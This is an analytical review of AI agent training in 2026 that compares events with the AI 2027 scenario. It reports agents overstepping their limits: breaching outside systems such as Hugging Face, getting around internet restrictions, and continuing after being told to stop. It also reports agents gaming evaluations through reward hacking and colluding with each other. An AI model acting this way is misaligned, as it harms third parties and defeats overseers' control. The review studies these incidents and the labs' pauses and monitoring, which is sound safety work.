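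*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the data company Snowflake, studied what goes wrong when attempts and weight updates overlap. Six chips ran attempts while two trained the model, so the weights could change several times during one attempt. To test the system, they trained Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on 160 tasks it could already solve at least once in four tries. Two publicly available training systems reached about 70% success and then became unstable.

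Some of the causes were mundane. Scaffolds accepted badly written commands, so training reinforced the model's bad formatting whenever the attempt succeeded. The software that ran the model and the software that trained it rounded numbers differently. One chip also had 186 requests while the others had eight each, which delayed some attempts until they were too old to use. Spreading the requests more evenly cut discarded attempts from 27 per update to fewer than one and nearly halved the time per update. With all its corrections, the Snowflake team reached 95.8% on the 160 tasks.

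It then trained the same model on 3,606 existing tasks from R2E-Gym, with no new algorithm. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. A rival project, FrogNano, had reached 61.5% from the same starting model by generating new tasks during training, but used about six times as many attempts.

The team also audited the tasks. Of 17,861 that passed the usual automatic checks, 5,351 would give full reward to a plausible but wrong repair, which could encourage reward hacking. Another 1,233 had tests that required something the user's report did not mention, so the team rewrote those reports. Training on the 7,500 tasks that remained after the audit, with further improvements to some tests, raised the score to 65.0%.

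### How much depends on the set-up

The Snowflake team warns that a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is, and other results from the year support this. Without further training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31.3% on SWE-bench Verified in Pu and colleagues' tests, which limited the agent's text to about 36,000 tokens. It scored 41.2% in Liufu and colleagues' tests, with a limit of about 64,000 tokens, and 56.2% in the Snowflake team's, with a limit of about 131,000. The tests also used different scaffolds.

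The 25-point spread is larger than the gain most of these projects report from training. Qwen3.5-4B scored higher before training in the Snowflake team's set-up than it did after training with FC-SWE. Only comparisons within one project are therefore very informative about a method, and even those depend on how carefully the team tuned the alternative. The known faults of SWE-bench Verified matter less here than in a comparison of commercial models, because each project tests its model on the same tasks before and after training.

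In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare two optimisers, the rules that turn training results into changes in the weights. They report that Muon, combined with several other changes, works better than their baselines. Their evidence is weaker because they measure success only on training tasks and in selected runs, and the Snowflake team's experiments show that a good training curve can be misleading.

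### Making machine-learning experiments quick enough

Training an agent to do machine-learning research takes longer still, because the agent has to train models to test its ideas. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that one run of an agent's code took nearly 200 seconds on average. At that rate, eight attempts with 20 runs each would take almost nine hours of computing, compared with 40 minutes at 15 seconds per run.

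Processing large datasets took most of the time, so the team built artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 examples. Shrinking real datasets would have invalidated their fixed tests and the human scores that go with them. A group of language models takes the structure of a real task and moves it to a new subject, so a task about recognising animals might become one about grading damage to roads. A program then generates the images and assigns the correct answers by a hidden rule, such as the proportion of edges in the picture plus random noise. Simple methods, each better than the last, provide a series of target scores, so an agent can earn partial credit.

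The artificial tasks ran more than 13 times as fast. Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on them and tested the models on MLE-bench Lite, which consists of 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. The models won between 20.3% and 66.9% more medals than versions trained by imitation. These gains are relative, so a model that had won medals in 10% of competitions would rise to between 12% and 17%. The improvement on real competitions suggests that practice on tiny datasets also helps models work with larger ones.

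*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps real Kaggle tasks but changes how often the agent learns from them. It treats all the decisions between one experiment and the next as a unit and scores that unit when the experiment finishes, so training can begin before a 12-hour attempt is over. Code that crashes scores −1, a valid result below medal standard about −0.4, a bronze or silver result about 1, and a gold result about 2. Each valid result after the first gains 0.2 if it is better than the previous one and loses 0.2 if it is worse.

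Their model, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, won medals in 72.7% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions, up from 37.9%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% with the same scaffold. The gain came from both reinforcement learning and imitation of stronger models, so it does not measure the effect of the scoring method alone. The result still matters for the AI 2027 scenario, in which agents become valuable because they can run experiments. However, a Kaggle competition supplies the question and the measure of success, and choosing those is a large part of research.

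### What developers disclose

Chinese developers provided some of the best evidence that large companies use these methods. Li and colleagues state that Z.AI used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2, an openly available model with 750 billion weights. Their experiments used two much smaller models, so it is unclear how much the method contributed to GLM-5.2.

Alibaba's disclosure comes closer to a test on a leading model. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.8 2.4T, the company's flagship, on attempts of about 700,000 tokens each. Its score on NL2RepoBench, where agents build a complete software project from a description, rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps. So a strong model could still gain from practice on long projects. But Kokotajlo's forecast depends on how much a tenfold increase in such training would help, which one before-and-after comparison does not show.

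A DeepSeek paper describes DeepSeek Elastic Compute, the system the company uses to run large numbers of sandboxes, or isolated software environments, for its own agent training. Cui and colleagues cite its observation that agent training leaves much of a computer's ordinary processing power and memory unused, and they use that spare capacity for SWE-MILE's second copy of the software.

Less is public about the products of the leading American companies. Wang and colleagues say that the most capable scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are closed and change quickly. Alibaba therefore built its system to train models through a scaffold without access to the scaffold's internal workings. Rebuilding such a scaffold would be impractical and would train the model under different conditions from those in which people use it.

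### Does training on code help with other work?

The year's experiments offer some evidence that skills carry over to related tasks, though not always. Models trained on software repairs with CompactionRL also improved on the more varied command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench. In the SPROUT experiments, ordinary GRPO training on repairs raised the model's score on a repair benchmark by 12 points but lowered its Terminal-Bench score by 10, while SPROUT raised both. Transfer from one kind of coding to another therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the similarity of the tasks.

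AppWorld is closer to office work because its tasks involve everyday applications, although the agent operates them by writing code. After practising on only 90 tasks, Pu and colleagues' model improved greatly on the test with unfamiliar applications. This counts against a strong version of Patel's objection that companies will need a new environment for every skill. But the new applications share an interface with the old ones, so this is a much smaller step than learning how a particular laboratory prepares its slides. The team trained its software-repair agent separately from a different model, so that agent is not evidence of transfer.

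Du and colleagues make the broadest claim, reporting that MLExpert also improved at scientific tasks, at designing better scaffolds for agents and at optimising algorithms. Its training included tasks drawn from papers in *Nature* and related journals as well as coding examples and machine-learning competitions, so the improvement in science did not come purely from learning to code. All of these tasks let the agent run an experiment, read a score and try again. Skill at that cycle could be useful in much of AI research, but is less likely to help where nobody can score an attempt quickly.

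## Summer 2026: unintended behaviour and pauses in agent training

An agent that can run an experiment, read the score and try again may also learn to raise the score in ways its developers did not intend. In 2025 most known cases were minor. Douglas, for example, described models that wrote the expected test values into their code. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Both companies then paused part of their agent training.

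### How a final score can reward the wrong behaviour

The usual training methods reinforce every action in a successful attempt, however the agent succeeded. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 2% of the time. The agent looks for a shortcut, such as a copy of the answer, in 5% of attempts, and half of those succeed. Out of 100 attempts, honest work produces 1.9 successes (95 × 0.02) and shortcuts produce 2.5 (5 × 0.5). More than half of the reinforced attempts are therefore cheats, although the agent rarely tries to cheat. If the task has no honest solution, perhaps because a test is broken, every reinforced attempt is a cheat.

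Training rewards persistence for a similar reason. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck scores zero, the same as one that carries on and fails, so carrying on is the better choice if it has any chance of success. Developers want agents to persist when the obstacle is a difficult bug, but not when it is a security restriction. A score based only on the result does not distinguish between the two.

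A developer could give an agent partial credit for stopping and reporting failure. If that credit were 0.3 of the reward for success, continuing would have a higher expected reward only when the chance of success was above 30%. The agent would then abandon many hard tasks that it could sometimes solve. Giving the credit only when a task is impossible is safer, but the developer has to know which tasks are impossible.

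OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes persistence in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's public instructions ask for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour getting around its internet restrictions and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. The training method it found was good, and several later record-breaking entries used it.

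OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long attempts, and that steps that were each acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved. It paused internal use of the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can halt the work. It then restored limited access.

### Notes to a reviewer who did not exist

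Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a harmless example of reward hacking from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that didn't mention one. It also added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model without these habits, and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again.

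By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system, and required repaired environments to pass a new review. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Some faulty environments still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

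Penalising an agent whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to avoid detection rather than stop cheating. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to reduce this risk. For the same reason, it tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, though it found it had accidentally done so in some runs. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

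To find out whether small cheats could lead to worse behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model was then willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete a task. It had behaved much better before this training. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause serious misbehaviour. But the training was far more concentrated than a normal run, so the experiment does not establish what caused the real incidents.

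### The incidents disclosed in July

The most serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model responsible was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a weakness in a program to obtain hidden text. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, gained internet access, and broke into outside systems to look for solutions.

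Some agents left after writing that the activity was clearly unethical. One stopped because it recognised that it had no authorisation, but continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

In many cases the agents had found the hidden text days earlier by cheating. They had read online that the evaluation also checked whether an agent used the intended method, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

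METR investigated the attack alongside Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined it. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer rather than steal the answers, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the evaluation.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions said the models had no internet access.

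In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and revised its explanation. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the most worrying case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

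### Training or badly configured tests?

Both companies attribute the incidents to a mixture of the two. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their environment more often as one training run went on, and that training had reinforced this. It says this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. Unauthorised communication also increased during training, and OpenAI thinks it came from teaching agents to work in teams.

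The test conditions made the incident worse. OpenAI's models had never previously solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also ran the test without the monitoring it used elsewhere. It says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its staff had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

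Anthropic's incidents depended more directly on a configuration error, since the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single cause. The reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued.

The most informative comparisons change either the test or the model and keep the other the same. OpenAI's model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when it ran with the instructions and scaffold of the public ChatGPT product, so the set-up matters a great deal. Anthropic put several models through the same simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Because the test was the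 same, this difference must come from the models, and so largely from their training. However, the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, which makes the 30% figure hard to interpret.

Similar but milder behaviour occurred outside security tests. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a report from October in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite being told to stop before submitting it. Anthropic restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations and began to remove or repair training environments that rewarded models for working around limits on their tools.

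### What the companies paused

The pauses were partial, and most lasted only a few weeks.

| Company | What it paused | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | OpenAI first tested its safeguards in smaller runs |
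| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, ending by 31 August for most | Some environments stayed paused for review |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

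The September pause began after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Agents now practise on stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, which is also the source of the dates in the table. OpenAI had first tried keeping a few connections for purposes such as logging, but agents it used to test them found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company then decided to train its most advanced models entirely offline until it has adequate safeguards.

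In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. By then it had resumed training its most capable models, still without internet access.

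### Whether the pauses slowed progress

The clearest effect was that an update planned for October did not reach customers until mid-November. OpenAI also acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. It is much less clear whether capability progress slowed.

The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped for that long, the time horizon would be about 13% shorter than without the pauses, assuming a doubling time of four months, or 18% shorter with a doubling time of 89 days. METR's measurements of recent models are far too imprecise to detect a difference of that size. Other research also continued during the pauses, so progress did not stop completely.

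GPT-6.2 Astra at least shows that OpenAI's models kept improving. OpenAI says the model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It was OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The pauses may still have slowed progress, because nobody knows how good the model would have been without them.

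The new safeguards may eventually slow progress more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed computing budget, that leaves about a sixth less for the work itself. Training offline may also prepare agents less well for live websites, which change and respond in ways that stored pages do not.

### What AI 2027 expected

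*AI 2027* anticipated some of the causes. Agent-1's training makes it a capable hacker, and in contrived demonstrations it hides evidence that it has failed a task so that it gets a better rating. But the scenario has no serious incidents of this kind or pauses in 2026. In January 2027, the company's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably escape and copy itself if it tried to. A serious debate about halting work on the most advanced model begins in October 2027.

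Real agents were therefore causing serious incidents earlier than in the scenario, even though their measured abilities had developed more slowly. Either the scenario assumed that breaking out would require a more capable model, or it underestimated how many weaknesses ordinary test environments contain. The behaviour also differed from the scenario's account of late 2027, when an AI secretly works towards long-term goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. Some of OpenAI's agents started collecting access and passwords for their group instead of working on their own tasks, but the group had formed to pass an evaluation.

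The scenario also assumes that competition makes stopping very difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they were close rivals, which counts against the strongest version of that assumption. However, the pauses lasted only a few weeks, and both companies continued other work on their models.

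## June to November 2026: agents in real work

While OpenAI and Anthropic were repairing the environments they use to train and test agents, AI companies began to release figures on how agents perform in the companies' own research. OpenAI published data in September and November. Google included a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks. The tasks in OpenAI's and Google's data are jobs that researchers needed done, rather than tasks chosen because a program could score them. They also come from AI research, the field that matters most for *AI 2027*.

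### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI's data come from requests its research staff made to coding agents during their work. OpenAI explained in September that it used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and plotted only points based on data from at least 50 sessions and 50 people.

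OpenAI's task lengths, unlike METR's, are all estimates. The published success rates also leave out uncertain outcomes, and it is easier to tell whether a training run restarted than whether an analysis was sound. If agents do worse at work that is hard to judge, the rates are too high.

In the September figures, a task counted as a success even if a researcher had stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

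On 18 November OpenAI reported a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The November update also used a revised method, as Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so these rates do not continue the September series.

### Good at watching, worse at building

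The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its update, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The communication and analysis rows each cover a whole phase of research, while the other rows are narrower.

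| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% |

The lowest rate is for writing code to serve models, even though coding had improved quickly over the previous two years. This code has to fit into a large existing system and run very efficiently. The AI tools in METR's 2025 trial had similar difficulty when developers used them on big projects they knew well. The 29% rate for environments matters for agency training itself, because companies cannot yet leave agents to supply the environments it needs on their own.

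Success rates can also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers change what they ask for. OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve code for serving models. If monitoring grows from a tenth of these requests to half, the combined success rate rises from 30% to 52%.

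Between January and August, agents' work grew especially noticeably in technical help and monitoring runs, the two activities with the highest success rates. This would tend to raise the overall rates, but researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower them. The published figures compare tasks of similar length, which removes some of the second effect, but they do not hold the kind of work constant.

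### More agents, and people still supplying the ideas

Use of agents grew even faster than their success rate. OpenAI values it at the prices it charges outside customers.

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | More than $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

In October, agents ran each day for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, 11 times as much as in May. At their busiest times, about two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. As recently as September, Fortune (2026) had described most of the researchers as using agents sparingly and hesitantly.

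OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer assisted by a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers find the agents useful despite the failures.

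Researchers gave people most of the credit for the ideas. Those who pretrained GPT-6 Astra attributed all its central ideas to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in later training and in safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to a person. Several said agents lacked research taste and produced work that needed close checking before anyone used it at scale.

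This matches the scenario's agent, which is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. One of the researchers had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam used the companies' data to find the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google's chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend.

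Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. Naam puts the original *AI 2027* projection at more than 100 times the length of real tasks. He concludes that benchmarks and forecasts seriously exaggerate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

Some of the gap comes from different definitions of human time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If the companies estimated how long their own researchers would take, adjusting by a factor of ten would reduce the gaps to factors of about three and four. METR's small comparison of its staff with contractors gave widely varying ratios, so this adjustment is very uncertain. *AI 2027* had defined its horizons on METR's scale and warned that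 real work might differ, as Naam acknowledges. The factor of 100 therefore counts more against a literal reading of the projection than against the projection itself.

Impossible requests make a high success threshold particularly hard to reach. If a tenth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent scores 90%, and an agent has to complete 89% of the feasible tasks to score 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, only a perfect agent could reach 80%. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but researchers at work do not know in advance which of their requests can be fulfilled. Naam's adjustment accounts for impossible requests at OpenAI, but its size depends on how many failures he attributes to the request.

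### Two growth rates from the same four numbers

Naam's strongest claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict. Yet the success rates in OpenAI's two bands of longer tasks had roughly doubled or more since March. A rough calculation, which neither OpenAI nor Naam published, shows how both can be true. It uses only the four success rates in OpenAI's summary and METR's logistic curve.

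1. Take the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.
2. In March the odds of success were 0.23/0.77, or 0.30, for the shorter tasks and 0.13/0.87, or 0.15, for the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, so the slope β was about 1.
3. With that slope, a task with even odds is 0.30 times as long as 2.8 hours, or about 51 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 13 minutes.
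4. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the length reduced them by only 37%, so β was about 0.66. The 50% horizon was then 133 minutes. The 80% horizon was shorter by a factor of 4^(1/0.66), or about eight, which gives 16 minutes.

| Horizon | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

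On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew rapidly, at close to the benchmark rate, while the 80% horizon grew very little, so agents became much more likely to complete a long job but hardly more dependable on a short one.

The 80% row is less reliable than the 50% row. The 80% horizon in October is much shorter than the tasks OpenAI measured, so a small error in the slope changes it a lot. If the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks that month had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been about ten. The 50% horizon, which is close to the length of the measured tasks, would have stayed between 126 and 139 minutes in either case.

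The near-standstill also depends on using a separate slope for each month. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, a slope shared by all models usually predicts results better. If March and October both have the average slope of 0.83, both horizons quadruple in those seven months, the 50% horizon from 37 minutes to 150 and the 80% horizon from 7 minutes to 28.

That is very close to what the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so seven months at that pace would multiply the 80% horizon by 3.8.

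Naam worked from OpenAI's longer monthly series, which is better evidence about the 80% horizon than two bands of long tasks. His 16-minute estimate agrees with the October result in the table, although only his includes an upward adjustment. So the curve probably did get flatter. One possible reason is that unclear instructions or broken tools cause a steady share of short requests to fail, however good the model is. A flat 80% horizon would then partly reflect the researchers' requests and tools.

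### Why a failed attempt can still save time

Naam's measure covers work that an agent finishes alone. Most researchers can also correct the agent and carry on, and the time they save depends heavily on how much correcting is needed.

Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours by hand, an agent completes it alone 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the researcher has to start again by hand after every failure, each job takes them an average of 1 hour 52 minutes, which is 1.6 times as fast as working without the agent. If a failed attempt usually needs only half an hour of correction, the average falls to 31 minutes with the same success rate, which is nearly six times as fast.

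A company could therefore use agents to speed up its research a great deal, even if the agents seldom finish long jobs without help. METR found signs of this at Anthropic.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to the newsletter thezvi, which reproduces long extracts, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, staff numbers and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

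METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. An earlier estimate of 1.7, from the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, left out the newest internal models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

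METR then combined the index with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

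Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

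The index may also exaggerate improvement in work that is harder to check, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the result.

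### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Naam called it irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress to publish so little.

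Readers can still see the index results that support a doubling, one of METR's two main conclusions, but the cuts hide most of the reasons for the other, which attributes the doubling to AI. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

METR used its access to criticise Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also said Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

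### Converting the result into AI 2027's multiplier

METR's factor of two covers all improvement in the models, whereas the progress multiplier in *AI 2027* covers algorithms only. Reversing the scenario's formula for the overall pace, (M + 1)/2, converts an overall speed-up of a into a multiplier of

M = 2a − 1

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it raised the overall pace by a factor of about 1.8, which gives a multiplier of 2.6. Applying the same share to METR's low and high figures gives multipliers of 1.5 and 4.2. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 1.9 at the end of the year and 3 in January 2027.

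METR's central estimate is therefore a few months ahead of the scenario, and its low estimate is behind. That would be a large change from the end of 2025, when the AI Futures Project thought its own prediction for the multiplier was too high. The comparison is rough because METR's baseline includes months in which AI already helped a little, and AECI covers only well-specified tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar conversion and then works back to the researchers. She took no part in her METR colleagues' study. If AI has doubled overall progress, she estimates that better algorithms must be arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

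speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which makes the next ones harder to find. Cotra therefore thinks the gain in labour had to be about tenfold by October. She compares this to a researcher doing ten days of work in one day, which is more than a company would gain by hiring ten times as many people.

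She notes that her result is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls. The agreement adds little evidence, since METR put almost no weight on those polls. Her result is also sensitive to her assumption about labour and experiments. If labour counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, a threefold increase in algorithmic progress would need about five times as much labour instead of nine. Either way, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress, because labour is only one input.

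### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's result on training compute addresses only part of this argument, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff, which could speed up progress even if training compute grew no faster than before. METR had access to data on several of these inputs, but outsiders can't check how it separated their effects from AI's.

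Naam adds that Anthropic's public models improved quickly partly because the company was catching up with the leaders. Copying a known approach is usually easier than finding a new one, so a company might lose some of that speed once it reaches the front.

OpenAI's figures partly support this objection. Its researchers also use agents heavily, yet it measures progress in leading models at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% above Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If agents had doubled the pace at both companies, the difference should be larger. But most of the growth in OpenAI's use of agents came after May 2026, so an average that starts in August 2025 would largely miss a recent acceleration. The two companies also use different versions of the index.

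Other internal measures from Anthropic support a large increase in the use of AI but do not establish its effect on progress. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research work that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, so if a model misjudged what counts as leading, the error could affect the whole series.

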